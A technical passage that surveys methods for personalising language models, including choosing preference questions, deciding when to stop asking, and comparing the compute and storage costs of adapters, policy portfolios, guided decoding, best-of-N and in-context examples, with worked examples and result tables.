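Suppose c is 0.1 and a user has answered eight questions in which the responses differed by 1 in brevity only, and two in which they differed by 1 in formality only. The estimated weights are near zero, so p(1 − p) is about 0.25 for every answer. The diagonal entries of H are then 8 × 0.25 + 0.1 = 2.1 for brevity and 2 × 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.6 for formality, and the other entries are zero. The corresponding entries of the inverse are 0.48 and 1.67. The table compares three possible next questions in which the vector of differences between the responses has the same length.

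| Next question | Difference in brevity and formality | dᵀH⁻¹d |
|---|---|---|
| Brevity only | (1, 0) | 0.48 |
| Both equally | (0.71, 0.71) | 1.07 |
| Formality only | (0, 1) | 1.67 |

The next question should be about formality, because the answer would reduce the variance of the formality weight from 1.67 to 1.18. Another answer about brevity would reduce the brevity weight's variance only from 0.48 to 0.43. If the predictions stay near 50%, the rule selects six formality questions in a row before the two weights are equally well known.

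The rule has a weakness once the weights move away from zero. It measures how uncertain the prediction is but leaves out the factor p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the new answer. Two pairs may both score 1.67 even though p is 0.5 for one and 0.95 for the other. Multiplying by p(1 − p) gives 0.42 for the first and 0.08 for the second, so the first is the better question. A developer can add this factor with almost no extra computation.

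Choosing a pair also takes little computation if the developer has a stored bank of response pairs. With six base functions, scoring 10,000 pairs takes about half a million multiplications, which a computer does in milliseconds. PReF can instead generate a new pair. It finds the direction in which the weights are least certain, then writes one response half a step along it and another half a step the opposite way. In the example, one response would be slightly more formal than usual and the other slightly less formal, but the user would have to wait for both.

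In a test with simulated users, 15 questions chosen by PReF's rule worked as well as more than 40 random ones. At 30 seconds per question, that saves each user over 12 minutes. The study with volunteers does not confirm this saving, because the researchers estimated every volunteer's weights from the chosen questions and used the random ones only for evaluation.

The same principle works without user weights. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) describes a system that estimates which training users a new user most resembles, and picks the comparison expected to give the most information about that resemblance. Suppose four training users are equally likely matches, and the new user always answers as their match did. A comparison that splits the four evenly gives one bit of information, a three-to-one split gives 0.81 bits, and a comparison on which all four agree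 gives none.

### Allowing for wrong answers

Users sometimes misread a response or press the wrong button. Oh, Lee and Ok (2024), in *Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization*, designed a method called AMPLe to tolerate such mistakes. AMPLe assumes that the developer already has reward functions for a few named attributes, such as helpfulness and humour, and that each user's weights on them are non-negative and sum to one.

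At first, AMPLe treats every possible set of weights as equally likely. After each answer, it multiplies the probability of the sets that agree with the answer by 1 − γ and the probability of those that disagree by γ, then rescales the total to one. It then picks the question that splits the total probability most evenly between the two answers, so either answer counts against sets of weights that hold about half of the probability.

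Suppose γ is 0.2 and the user answers the first question wrongly. The probability of the half of the possibilities that contains the true weights falls from 50% to 20%. A correct answer to a question with the same split brings it back to 50%, and another raises it to 80%. If γ were zero, the first mistake would have permanently ruled out the true weights.

The Bradley–Terry model also tolerates mistakes, but here the developer has to know how reliable the user is. If a user is more consistent than the developer assumes, the model can fit their answers only by making the weights more lopsided, because the weights have to sum to one. Oh and colleagues prove that such an estimate may never converge on the true weights, even with unlimited random questions.

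In simulations, responses based on AMPLe's estimates beat those based on random questions and AMPLe's update 75.7% of the time, and those based on chosen questions and the usual update 83.9% of the time. The update therefore mattered at least as much as the choice of questions. With four attributes, the estimate took about 20 answers to converge when users made no mistakes and about 40 when they made some. Forty answers is a lot to ask for only four attributes, especially since the developer has to define them in advance.

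### Asking only what affects the choice

If the user needs just one good response, the developer does not have to learn all the weights. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) introduced UserAlign, which generates a pool of responses to a request and searches for the user's favourite. In each question, the user compares the response that currently looks best with the rival that could beat it by the most under any taste that fits the user's answers so far. UserAlign treats every answer as correct, so each one rules out all the tastes that conflict with it. This narrows the possibilities much faster than the Bradley–Terry model does.

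The researchers tested UserAlign on 960 paid participants. Some judged food recommendations from a pool of 20 responses by their own tastes. After ten questions, UserAlign's final choice beat the model's default response 85.8% of the time, compared with 76.7% when the questions used random pairs of responses. Both methods fitted the same kind of model to the answers and returned its top response, so the difference came from the questions. A response picked at random from the pool won only 43.8% of the time, so the pool was on average no better than the default.

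The advantage over random pairs was 1.8 standard errors, so chance could explain it. For images, it was 3.2 points after 20 questions, well within sampling error. The advantage was larger when participants played a described character instead of following their own tastes: 10.9 points for food and 8.5 for images. The study suggests that choosing the questions helps real people, but by less than the simulations imply.

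UserAlign's main drawback is that it starts again with every request. Ten questions may be reasonable for choosing a logo or the wording of a wedding speech, but not for everyday conversation.

MPG-DPO, the method of Zhang and colleagues, avoids questions that the user's past answers already settle. An automatic evaluator scores responses for correctness, completeness, clarity, conciseness and quality of reasoning, so each past choice shows a trade-off that the user accepts. For example, a user might have chosen one response that was 2 points more correct but 1 point less clear than the alternative, and another that was equally correct but 1 point clearer. MPG-DPO assumes that any combination of these two changes is also an improvement. A response that is 4 points more correct and 1 point less clear must then be better, because the difference equals twice the first change plus the second.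 A difference of 1 point more correct and 1 point less clear cannot be built this way, so the user's preference is still unknown and worth asking about.

The method uses this reasoning to discard every response that another in the pool clearly beats. From the rest, it picks the pair whose comparison differs most across the remaining trade-offs. To limit the effect of mistakes, it ignores a new answer from the user that contradicts everything it has inferred so far.

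Zhang and colleagues used the chosen comparisons to train whole policies with online DPO, in which the model keeps generating new responses and learning from judgements of them. The table gives win rates for a 7-billion-parameter model on two standard sets of prompts, with the same number of judgements for each method.

| How the method picks pairs | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online DPO | 59.0% | 54.7% |
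| Most information about the attribute weights | 59.2% | 55.0% |
| MPG-DPO without discarding responses | 58.9% | 54.7% |
| MPG-DPO with random pairs after discarding | 59.0% | 54.8% |
| Full MPG-DPO | 60.7% | 56.0% |

The rule in the second row is close to PReF's, and it hardly improved on ordinary online DPO. MPG-DPO gained between one and two points, but only when it both discarded responses and chose among the rest. A language model with its own preferences stood in for the user and made all the judgements. It is unknown whether the gain would hold for a person who answers 15 questions.

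### Whether random questions are good enough

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent benefit from actively choosing comparisons for online DPO. The active method first picks the prompts on which the model's responses are most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest difference in the reward implied by the model. The paper compares this method with random pairs, using the same number of labels. The table gives win rates over the starting model for training on harmlessness, with the random result first and the active one second.

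| Automated judge | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 77.1%, 72.7% | 60.9%, 61.5% | 73.6%, 72.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 85.5%, 78.5% | 85.1%, 66.4% | 68.5%, 65.1% |
| Beaver | 86.3%, 87.5% | 60.2%, 60.5% | 54.9%, 75.9% |
| DeBERTa | 73.7%, 96.5% | 97.9%, 96.7% | 78.9%, 97.4% |

Active selection and random pairs each did better in six of the 12 cases. Random pairs did better with GPT-5-mini on all three models. Active selection's large leads came from cases where the result for random pairs varied by 20 to 39 points across only three training runs. Experiments with GPT-5 judges and a 7-billion-parameter model also showed no clear advantage for active selection.

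Active selection did make training more stable in some cases. With the Beaver and DeBERTa judges, random selection reduced Gemma-2B's accuracy on general benchmarks by an average of 9.6 and 12.4 points respectively, whereas active selection left it almost unchanged. With DeBERTa, the weakest judge, Llama-3.2-3B lost 11.5 points under random selection and 0.9 under active selection. A damaged model can still have a high win rate. In one example, Gemma-2B ended up producing only empty responses, yet its win rate with the Beaver judge was above 70%.

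This stability required much more time. One cycle of selecting comparisons and updating the model took 181 seconds with active selection, about 20 times as long as the 9 seconds with random selection. Oh and colleagues conclude that this makes active selection hard to justify as a default.

The result is weaker evidence about estimating a few weights for one person, for several reasons. Online DPO changes a whole policy, and pretrained models already produce much of what a general judge rewards, so choosing examples cleverly may improve little. But pretraining does not teach a model an individual's tastes. Automated judges supplied the labels, so extra labels took no human time, whereas personalisation has to save a person's time. The 20-fold slowdown came from generating and scoring many new responses, which PReF avoids when it uses a stored bank of responses.

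The selection rules also differ. The active method in *Random Is Hard to Beat* favours pairs of responses with a large implied difference in reward. The model already predicts with confidence which response in such a pair is better, so the user's answer seems predictable. PReF selects questions where the model's prediction could be badly wrong. *Random Is Hard to Beat* tested only one active method, so its results don't rule out an advantage for others.

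*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents CAPE, a method that learns from past users how preferences go together, then asks a new user directly about up to five of 15 criteria, such as humour or formal definitions. With simulated users, five questions chosen by CAPE closed 24% of the gap between a response for the average user and one written with full knowledge of the individual. Five random questions closed 21%, and six random questions did as well as five chosen by CAPE.

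Choosing the questions well therefore saved only one question. Knowing which preferences tend to occur together mattered much more. Without that knowledge, performance stayed close to the population average however many questions the user answered. A language model that was only told to ask informative questions did far worse than a method that used the average preferences and asked nothing.

The savings may differ so much partly because the question banks differ. Suppose 80% of the pairs in a bank differ only in brevity and 20% only in formality. Fifteen random questions include about three on formality, and it takes about 35 on average to get seven. A developer who chooses the questions can ask seven on formality and eight on brevity, for a total of 15. But if the bank is evenly balanced, 15 random questions include about seven or eight of each, and choosing them saves almost no questions.

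This suggests a simpler option: a fixed list of 10 to 20 varied questions that covers every base function. It needs no computation for each user, and because everyone judges the same pairs, the answers can also help train the shared functions. The main tests of PReF, AMPLe and UserAlign compared questions chosen for each user with random ones, so they do not show whether adapting the questions to each user beats a good fixed list. A developer should test the fixed list before building anything more complicated.

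### Other ways to ask

Users can also write down what they want. In the PRISM test described earlier, participants' own system prompts won less often than PReF with five answers (61.9% against 76.7%), but the test did not compare the two kinds of information fairly. A language model played each participant using a profile that contained the same system prompt, together with the person's age, values and other details. PReF's five answers could therefore reflect the whole profile, while the prompted model received only the system prompt. PReF also used a reward to steer the text as the model generated it, which may influence a response more strongly than an instruction does.

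There is better evidence that people cannot fully describe their own preferences. Lin and colleagues asked their nine experts to write down how they scored proposals. Adding these criteria to information about each expert's background made the adapted model less accurate for seven experts, by up to 13 points, and more accurate for only one. The experts wrote the criteria after scoring the proposals, so some may have been explanations they thought of later.

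A written statement can convey things that comparisons reveal slowly or not at all. A user can write "I am a nurse" or "never use tables" in a few seconds, but learning the same thing from comparisons might take many questions. A sensible approach is to start with the statement and use comparisons to correct it.

Asking users directly about named criteria is a middle course. In CAPE, users answer on a scale from 1 to 5 or say that they have no preference. With six possible replies, an answer can carry up to 2.6 bits, while a comparison carries at most one. But the simulated users cared about only two to four criteria on average, so they had no preference on many questions. The developer also has to think of the right criteria beforehand.

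Ratings of single responses can also carry more than one bit, but two users may give different ratings to responses they like equally. Comparing a user's ratings only with each other avoids this. An edit is more specific because it both provides a comparison between the draft and the user's version and shows exactly what the user changed. But people mostly edit responses they intend to use, and many edits correct mistakes rather than express a taste.

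Ordinary behaviour, such as copying a response or asking for a shorter one, takes the user no extra time but is harder to interpret. A long conversation may mean that the user is interested or that the model keeps misunderstanding them. Behaviour also shows only how the user reacts to the kinds of response they already get, so a system that always writes formally will never learn that the user would prefer something casual.

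### Noise, fatigue and changing tastes

Questions where the model predicts a near 50% chance of the user picking either response are the most informative in theory, but they are often the hardest to answer. Some are close because the model does not yet know the user, and others because the user is torn. PReF let its volunteers answer "neither", which spares users from guessing. Repeating a few questions with the responses in the opposite order shows how reliable a user is. If a user makes independent mistakes 10% of the time, the two answers agree 82% of the time, and if the error rate is 20%, they agree 68% of the time.

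In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026) report a test in which two of them judged which of two tutoring answers a described student would prefer. The two agreed on 69.6% of 204 comparisons, as would be expected if each made mistakes about 19% of the time. This rough human error rate is at the upper end of the 10–20% range that Oh, Lee and Ok used to test AMPLe, although judging for someone else is probably harder than judging for oneself.

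Such error rates are a problem for UserAlign, which assumes that every answer is correct. If a user is right 90% of the time, the chance of ten correct answers in a row is only 35%. UserAlign reduces the effect of wrong answers by using this assumption only to choose questions and decide when to stop, and picking the final response with an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit. A system that asks more questions, or keeps the answers for months, should allow for mistakes at every stage.

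None of these studies measured how quickly answers get worse as users tire, although fatigue is the usual argument for asking fewer questions. In the study by Pădurean and colleagues, sessions lasted about 7.5 minutes and included 18 judgements on average, or 25 seconds each. This is close to the 30 seconds assumed for short responses, but the participants were paid, and unpaid users may give up sooner.

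Asking during normal use spreads the effort out. Puech and colleagues study a tutor that shows two answers to every question and learns from which one the student picks. They add up how far both answers fall short of the best available one. If the best answer is worth 1 and the tutor shows answers worth 0.9 and 0.5, the total shortfall is 0.6. An informative pair can therefore have a large shortfall if one of its answers is bad. Their method, CODuel, starts each new student from a pattern learned from earlier students. In simulated sessions of 24 questions, it removed 44% to 48% of the avoidable shortfall that came from showing random pairs.

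Tastes can also change. When Lin and colleagues' experts rescored some of the proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point. This is weak evidence about how fast tastes change, because all the reported percentages are multiples of 12.5 and so could come from as few as eight scores. The experts may also have scored inconsistently rather than changed their minds.

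A simple way to deal with changes in a user's tastes is to give old answers less weight in the Hessian. If answers count half as much after six months, the entries in the worked example fall from 2.1 and 0.6 to 1.1 and 0.35. The variances rise to 0.91 and 2.86, and under PReF's rule the system starts asking about both tastes again. The developer has to estimate how quickly to reduce the weight, using data from users who have answered the same questions more than once.

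### When to stop

UserAlign stops asking questions when no other candidate in the pool could be better than its current choice by more than a set amount, ε, under any preferences consistent with the user's answers. A system that serves many different requests can use a similar test. The developer draws perhaps 20 sets of weights from a normal distribution centred on the current estimate, with covariance H⁻¹, and uses each set to score several stored responses to some typical prompts. If at least 18 of the 20 sets give the same response the highest score on most prompts, more answers would rarely change what the user sees.

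Asking questions until every weight is precise would take much longer. In the worked example, reaching a variance of 0.48 took eight answers about one base function, so six functions would need 48 answers. Many of those answers would improve weights that do not affect which response is best.

Each answer should also be worth the user's time. With simulated users, PReF's score rose by 1.2 points per answer between five and ten answers, but by only 0.2 points per answer between ten and 20. If those points correspond to better responses, an extra answer in the later range improves about two of the next 1,000 responses. Each improvement would have to save the user 15 seconds to make up for the 30 seconds spent answering. For someone who will make only 100 more requests, it would have to save two and a half minutes.

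A general assistant can reasonably start from the population average, ask roughly five varied questions, and continue only while the plausible weights for that user still lead to different best responses. Fifteen questions is a sensible upper limit unless the developer's tests show that later answers still help. If the user starts skipping questions or contradicting earlier answers, the assistant should stop sooner and learn the rest from normal use.

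## Generating personalised text within a compute budget

A user's weights can predict which of two responses the user would pick, but they don't affect the text a model generates until they steer the policy. A developer can train model weights for the user, adjust the probability of each token as the model writes, generate several responses and keep the best, or put the user's examples in the prompt. These options differ in how much fitting, storage and computation per response they require.

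The comparison below assumes a model with 8 billion parameters that uses 2 operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes. Writing a 500-token response then takes 8 × 10¹² operations. The figures below are multiples of this amount, so "280 responses" means the computation needed to write 280 such responses.

### Weights for each user

The most direct option is to train an adapter for each user. Suppose the developer runs DPO for three passes over 20 comparisons, with 500 tokens in each response. With the main model fixed, training takes about 4 operations per parameter per token, and the original model also has to process every response once. In total, this takes about as much computation as generating 280 responses of the same length. After that, the adapter adds well under 1% to the computation for each response.

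Storage is a bigger problem. At 40 megabytes each, adapters for a million users take up 40 terabytes, whereas storing six weights per user takes 24 megabytes in total. Each adapter also works with only one base model, so a developer who replaces that model has to train a new adapter for every user.

A single policy can serve everyone if it receives a vector describing the user. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, introduced P-DPO, which places ten learned "tokens" in front of the prompt. These are lists of numbers that take the place of word embeddings. Each user's list is the sum of a generic part, which all users share, and a personal offset. Training combines two DPO losses on the same comparisons:

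α × (loss with the user's own vector) + (1 − α) × (loss with the generic vector)

The second loss trains the generic vector to represent what people prefer on the whole, and the policy uses that vector for new users. For a model with 4,096 numbers per token, ten tokens take about 82 kilobytes per user, or 82 gigabytes for a million users. A low-rank version builds every user's vector from K shared ones, so with K = 10 it needs only ten weights per user.

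P-DPO saves storage, but it can't learn quickly from a new user's answers. Fitting a vector for that user requires backpropagating the error through the whole model, which takes about as much computation as training an adapter.

Li and colleagues tested P-DPO on six simulated users with preferences such as concise or unfriendly responses. With GPT-4 as the judge, P-DPO's responses beat those of ordinary DPO 91% of the time, and those of a model with the true preference in its prompt 70% of the time. On PRISM, three versions of P-DPO won between 62% and 66% of comparisons with ordinary DPO. The PRISM win rates are weaker evidence than they look because the test had only 76 samples and ties counted as wins for both sides. Half of the 20 test users were also new, so the policy used the generic vector for them, and any advantage on those users cannot have come from their own preference samples.

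### Merging a few policies

Another option is to train one policy for each base reward function and average their weights in the user's proportions:

θ_u = λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + … + λ_Jθ_J

Here θ_j is the list of weights of policy j. Merging six adapters takes far less computation than generating a single response. But a neural network's output is not linear in its weights, so the average of a concise model and a humorous one may not be concise and humorous. Merging tends to work only when the policies start from the same model and stay close to it.

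The evidence on the quality of merged models is mixed. *Persona-judge* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used reward models to score responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. The average was 0.87 for the original model, 0.80 for a merging method called Rewarded Soups and 0.33 for another, Personalized Soups. Yet when GPT-4 judged the responses, Personalized Soups had win rates of 72% for helpfulness and 92% for harmlessness. *Collaborative Personalized Preference Alignment for LLMs under Data Deficiency* (Yang, Yuan and Yang, 2026) found that Rewarded Soups almost matched the best earlier method with a Llama model (0.73 against 0.74), but with a Qwen model it did no better than the untrained model (0.37 for both). A developer therefore has to test merged policies at several mixtures, because tests of the original policies alone would not show whether merging lowers quality.

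### A small portfolio of policies

A developer can avoid merging by training a few complete policies and assigning each user to the nearest one. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) presents PALM, a method for choosing these policies. PALM works because a policy trained for one set of weights is usually almost as good for similar weights.

Let V_w(π) be the value of policy π to a user with weights w, which is its average weighted reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. PALM guarantees that for every non-negative w that sums to one, the portfolio contains a policy with

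V_w(π) ≥ (1 − ε) × (best possible value for w) − δ.

PALM starts from a grid of candidate weights, but trains a policy only where the existing ones may not be good enough. The best possible value is a convex function of the weights, so between two known points it can't rise above the straight line joining them. If the best value is 10 for a user who cares only about brevity and 6 for one who cares only about humour, it is at most 8 for a user who weighs them equally. If an existing policy already scores 7.8 for that user, a new one could improve on it by no more than 0.2, so PALM skips the training. At the end it removes redundant policies.

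| Task | Reward functions | Candidates in the grid | Policies tried | Policies kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths answers | 2 | 13 | 6 to 13 | 3 |
| Safety | 2 | 25 | 8 | 4 |
| General assistant | 3 | 61 | 14 | 6 |
| HelpSteer | 4 | 14,911 | 11 or 12 | 5 |

These portfolios are much smaller than the theoretical bound on their size. With J reward functions, the bound is J × (2 + (6/μ) × ln(1/a))^(J−1), where μ and a set the tolerances and ε is at most 2μ. For μ = 0.1 and a = 0.01, this is 556 policies for two functions and about ten trillion for six. The reason to expect a small portfolio is therefore the experiments, since the bound shows only that a finite one exists.

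PALM's portfolios usually had a smaller worst-case loss than portfolios of the same size trained on evenly spaced or random weights. PALM used more computation in this comparison, because it trained 11 or 12 policies on HelpSteer to keep five, while the baselines trained only five. But PALM's grid still generally did better than an evenly spaced grid in a further test with a similar number of training runs.

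Five full policies with 8 billion parameters take up about 80 gigabytes, however many users there are, and add no computation to generating a response. Each user needs to supply only 2.3 bits to choose among the five policies, compared with about 20 bits to specify six weights at a precision of 0.1. Users can also choose a policy by picking from sample responses, without specifying weights. The main drawback is that the guarantee covers only the given reward functions and non-negative weights, which cannot express dislikes.

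### Steering each token

Reward-guided decoding leaves the policy's weights alone and changes the probabilities of the next token. Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, do this with reward models that are themselves language models. The reward for a whole response is the sum of the log-probabilities that the reward model gives to its tokens, so every token has its own reward. For a user with weights λ, the score of each possible next token is

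log p(token) + (1/β) × Σ λ_j log p_j(token)

where p is the probability from the main model, p_j the probability from reward model j, and β controls how strongly the reward steers. The system turns the scores back into probabilities and samples from them.

Suppose the main model gives "Hello" a probability of 0.6 and "Hey" 0.4, while a reward model for informality gives them 0.2 and 0.8. With λ and β both at 1, the products are 0.12 and 0.32, so the chance of "Hey" rises from 40% to 73%. With β at 2, it rises only to 57%.

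Changing λ takes effect immediately and requires no training. *PAD* (2024), which guides decoding with learned features and the user's weights on them, promises the same advantage. But guidance adds computation for every token. A reward model as large as the main model doubles the computation, and six separate ones would multiply it by seven. A small reward model can also guide a large model. Xu and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter policy, which adds about 10%.

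Developers often try to use an ordinary reward model instead, but it is trained only on complete responses, so its score for a partial response may mean little. *TreeBoN* (2024) reports that a reward model's score for the first third of a long response had little correlation with its score for the whole. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) used 50 prompts and found a correlation of 0.51 after the first block of tokens and 0.97 after the third. The 0.97 figure is less reassuring if most of the response is already complete by the third block. The early tokens matter most for steering because they commit the model to a structure and tone.

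One way to score candidate tokens is to finish the response for each one and score the results. With ten candidates at each of 500 positions and an average of 250 tokens left to generate, that takes 1.25 million tokens, the length of 2,500 full responses. Scoring only at natural breaks in the text takes less computation. *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (2024) splits the text where the model is uncertain about what comes next, and reports that scores for these segments came closest to the accuracy of scores for full responses.

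GenARM avoids the problem by training its reward model to score individual tokens from the start. Xu and colleagues also proved that this form of reward model can represent any preference between whole responses that an ordinary reward model can. The proof does not fully cover the decoding rule, because rescaling the probabilities at each token only approximates rescaling them over all complete responses.

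### Checking tokens without a reward model

Persona-judge runs the same language model with two prompts, each describing a preference such as "helpful" or "harmless". It needs no training or reward model. The model drafts up to four tokens under one prompt and judges them under the other. If a token has probability q under the drafting prompt and p under the judging prompt, the system keeps it whenever p is at least q, and otherwise keeps it with probability p/q. After a rejection, the system samples a replacement from the tokens that are more probable under the judging prompt than under the drafting prompt. The two prompts then swap roles.

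This acceptance rule comes from speculative decoding, a technique for speeding up generation. The accepted tokens follow the judge's distribution exactly, whatever the draft proposes, so if the roles never changed, the model would write as if it had only the judge's prompt. The method blends the two preferences only by swapping the roles, so that each prompt controls alternate stretches of text.

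Speculative decoding saves time because the draft model is small, but in Persona-judge the draft model is as large as the judge. If the judge accepts 80% of drafted tokens, a round of four yields about 3.4 tokens and takes nine evaluations, so each response needs about 2.7 times the usual computation.

With drafts of four tokens, the average reward was 0.93, compared with 0.87 for the original model, but with the five other draft lengths from one to six tokens, the average was 0.86. GPT-4's judgements were more favourable. For most of the nine models tested, it preferred Persona-judge to a model given the same preferences in an ordinary prompt, with win rates from 47% to 92%. The method could suit people who can describe two or three wishes in words. It uses no preference samples, so it cannot discover a taste the user has not stated.

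### Writing several responses and keeping the best

Best-of-N sampling generates N responses, scores each with the user's reward function and shows the user the one with the highest score. It scores only whole responses, so it avoids the problem of scoring half-written text. Generating the responses for best-of-16 takes 16 times the computation of generating one. Scoring all 16 with an 8-billion-parameter reward model brings the total to 32 times.

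Generating more responses brings quickly diminishing returns. If the quality of responses follows a bell curve and the scores match the user's preferences perfectly, the best of four responses is on average 1.0 standard deviation above the mean, the best of 16 is 1.8 above and the best of 64 is 2.3 above. Going from 16 to 64 quadruples the computation but adds only a little over half a standard deviation. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the user's preferences, all these gains halve.

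*Rethinking Personalized Generation* measured how much a model's output could improve by generating several candidates and choosing the best, using nine datasets in which the model writes headlines, answers or recommendations for a particular user. The researchers generated 64 candidates per prompt and picked the one that shared the most wording with a text written for or by that user. The best candidate's score kept rising as the number of candidates increased to 64. When four general reward models with 7 or 8 billion parameters made the choice instead, they achieved at most 23% of this improvement, and on long answers their choices were no better than a single sample. The measured improvement is probably too high, because the highest of 64 word-overlap scores partly reflects luck.

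Their own ranker has 2.8 million parameters. While writing a response, the main model computes an internal summary of the request, the user's profile and the text so far. The ranker uses these summaries instead of processing everything again. It was trained on candidate responses labelled by their overlap with the user's text. It selected better responses than the general reward models on all nine datasets, and a version with 30 million parameters captured between 12% and 66% of the possible improvement.

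On one graphics processor, the ranker scored 64 candidates in 0.1 milliseconds, while the general reward models took 2.4 seconds on average. The current implementation computes the summaries separately, which adds 0.13 seconds. Generating the candidates takes nearly all the remaining time: 0.65 seconds for 64 short texts and about 11 seconds for 64 long answers.

But the ranker may not be choosing according to the user. On the recommendation datasets, the researchers replaced each user's profile or fitted parameters with another person's at the selection step, and the average result changed by at most 0.0008 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same was true of PReF, LoRe and the other trained methods in the comparison. The rankers seem to have learned which candidates were better for anybody. This is still useful, but the personalisation came from including the user's profile in the prompt that generated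 the candidates.

Latency also limits N. A system can write the candidates in parallel, but it cannot show the first word until it has finished and scored all of them. At 50 tokens a second, a user waits at least ten seconds for a 500-token best-of-N response, whereas with ordinary generation they can start reading almost at once. This delay rules out a large N for live conversation but may be acceptable for a draft email or an overnight report.

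The same ranker can also steer a single response. When the model is uncertain about the next token, the system adjusts the probabilities to raise the ranker's score. The result was usually about as good as the ranker's choice from one to four candidates. However, the steered version always took the most probable token, while the candidates were sampled randomly. Steering less often gave about the same scores, so much of the gain may come from the lack of randomness.

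### Examples in the prompt, and the whole bill

With in-context learning, the model processes the user's examples with every request. Processing 8,000 tokens of examples takes 1.28 × 10¹⁴ operations, 16 times as many as generating the response. This is close to the extra computation for best-of-16, but it adds much less delay because the model can process many of these tokens at once. A processor that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second processes all 8,000 in about a third of a second.

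The system can avoid most of this computation by caching the intermediate results for the examples and reusing them for later requests. If a user makes ten requests in one session, the system processes the examples only once, which takes as much computation as generating 16 responses, or 1.6 per request. However, in a typical model of this size the cache takes about 130 kilobytes per token, so 8,000 tokens take about a gigabyte. Keeping it permanently for a million users would need a petabyte, 25 times as much storage as their adapters. It makes sense to keep the cache during a session and delete it afterwards.

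The table shows the extra computation for one user, measured in responses, and the individual storage for a million users. It leaves out shared training. It also leaves out attention to earlier text, which would add about a quarter to the computation for each new token after an 8,000-token prompt.

| Method | 10 requests | 1,000 requests | Storage for a million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio of policies | 0 | 0 | One label each |
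| Guided decoding, one reward model of equal size | 10 | 1,000 | 24 MB |
| 8,000 tokens of examples, cached for ten requests | 16 | 1,600 | About 32 GB of text |
| Persona-judge | 17 | 1,700 | A short description each |
| Best-of-16 with a tiny ranker | 150 | 15,000 | 24 MB |
| 8,000 tokens of examples, uncached | 160 | 16,000 | About 32 GB of text |
| Adapter | 280 | 280 | 40 TB |
| Best-of-16 with an 8-billion-parameter reward model | 310 | 31,000 | 24 MB |

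An adapter is one of the options that use the most compute for someone who makes ten requests, but it uses the second least for someone who makes 1,000. Its total compute falls below that of uncached examples after 18 requests, and below that of cached examples after 175. A service could therefore start every user with examples or a shared policy, and train adapters only for those who go on to make many requests.

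Training also takes longer than the operation count suggests, because small jobs leave much of the processor idle. In *FaST* (Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2025), fine-tuning a separate reward model for each of eight users took about 50 minutes in total on a data-centre graphics processor. At that rate, a million users would take almost 12 years on one processor. Fitting only a few weights for the same eight users took seven seconds on an ordinary CPU, which works out to about ten days for a million users.

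### Tuning a model on one short questionnaire

*FaST* examines whether a developer can tune a model for each user with fewer than 100 answers. Every user gets the same questionnaire and picks one of three or four responses to each question. A choice among four responses can carry up to two bits of information, twice the maximum for a choice between two.

The method has four steps:

1. GPT-4o reads the whole questionnaire, without anybody's choices, and proposes 20 features on which the responses differ, such as humour.
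2. A small language model scores every response from 1 to 5 on each feature. To reflect uncertainty, the method averages over the possible scores. If the model gives a 40% chance to a score of 3, 55% to a 4 and 5% to a 5, the result is 3.65.
3. A regression finds the user's 20 weights. It extends the Bradley–Terry model to more than two options, and the problem stays convex.
4. The policy writes several responses to each training question, the weighted features rank them, and training moves the policy towards the best. This cycle repeats several times.

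The features serve as base reward functions, but they come from the questionnaire's text and need no training users. All users judge the same responses, so the developer has to score the questionnaire only once.

Thonet and colleagues built two datasets. DnD has ten fantasy characters who choose among three actions in each of 129 situations. ELIP has eight users who choose among four explanations for each of 100 questions. These users differ in whether they want simple or expert, brief or detailed, and humorous or impersonal answers. GPT-4o made all the choices for the characters and users. The training set had 64 situations per character in DnD and 50 questions per user in ELIP.

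On new questions, the 20-weight reward model picked the user's choice 69.4% of the time on DnD and 75.3% on ELIP. A fully fine-tuned reward model scored 63.9% and 72.0%, but at least 96% on its training questions, a clear sign of overfitting. A language model with all the examples in its prompt scored only 45.5% and 30.0%, compared with 33% and 25% for guessing.

A language model rated each generated response on a five-point scale for how well it suited the user. The table shows the improvement over an unpersonalised model and the average win rate against it.

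| Method | DnD | ELIP | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examples in the prompt, with reasoning | 0.32 | 0.33 | 74.8% |
| DPO on the user's choices | 0.32 | 0.54 | 75.3% |
| Best-of-N with the *FaST* reward model | 0.25 | 0.19 | 64.4% |
| *FaST*, training on the best responses | 0.46 | 0.57 | 77.1% |
| *FaST*, training with online DPO | 0.48 | 0.42 | 77.8% |
| GPT-4o with the true description of the user | 0.84 | 0.80 | 94.9% |

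Prompting did much better here than at predicting choices, so its low accuracy above is a poor guide to how well a model writes from examples. Among the tuning methods, plain DPO comes close to *FaST* and needs no features or new responses. *FaST*'s advantage is clearest on DnD and when there is little data. The version of *FaST* that trains on the best responses still performed well with only 16 answers.

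That advantage takes a lot of computation. If the policy writes eight responses to each of 50 questions in three rounds, there are 1,200 responses to score. Reading each one 20 times with a 4-billion-parameter model takes ten times as much computation as writing it, so writing and scoring together take as much computation as writing about 13,200 responses per user, before any training. Caching the text that the 20 readings share could cut this sharply. Without caching, the computation would be hard to justify for most users, and plain DPO is the better first attempt.

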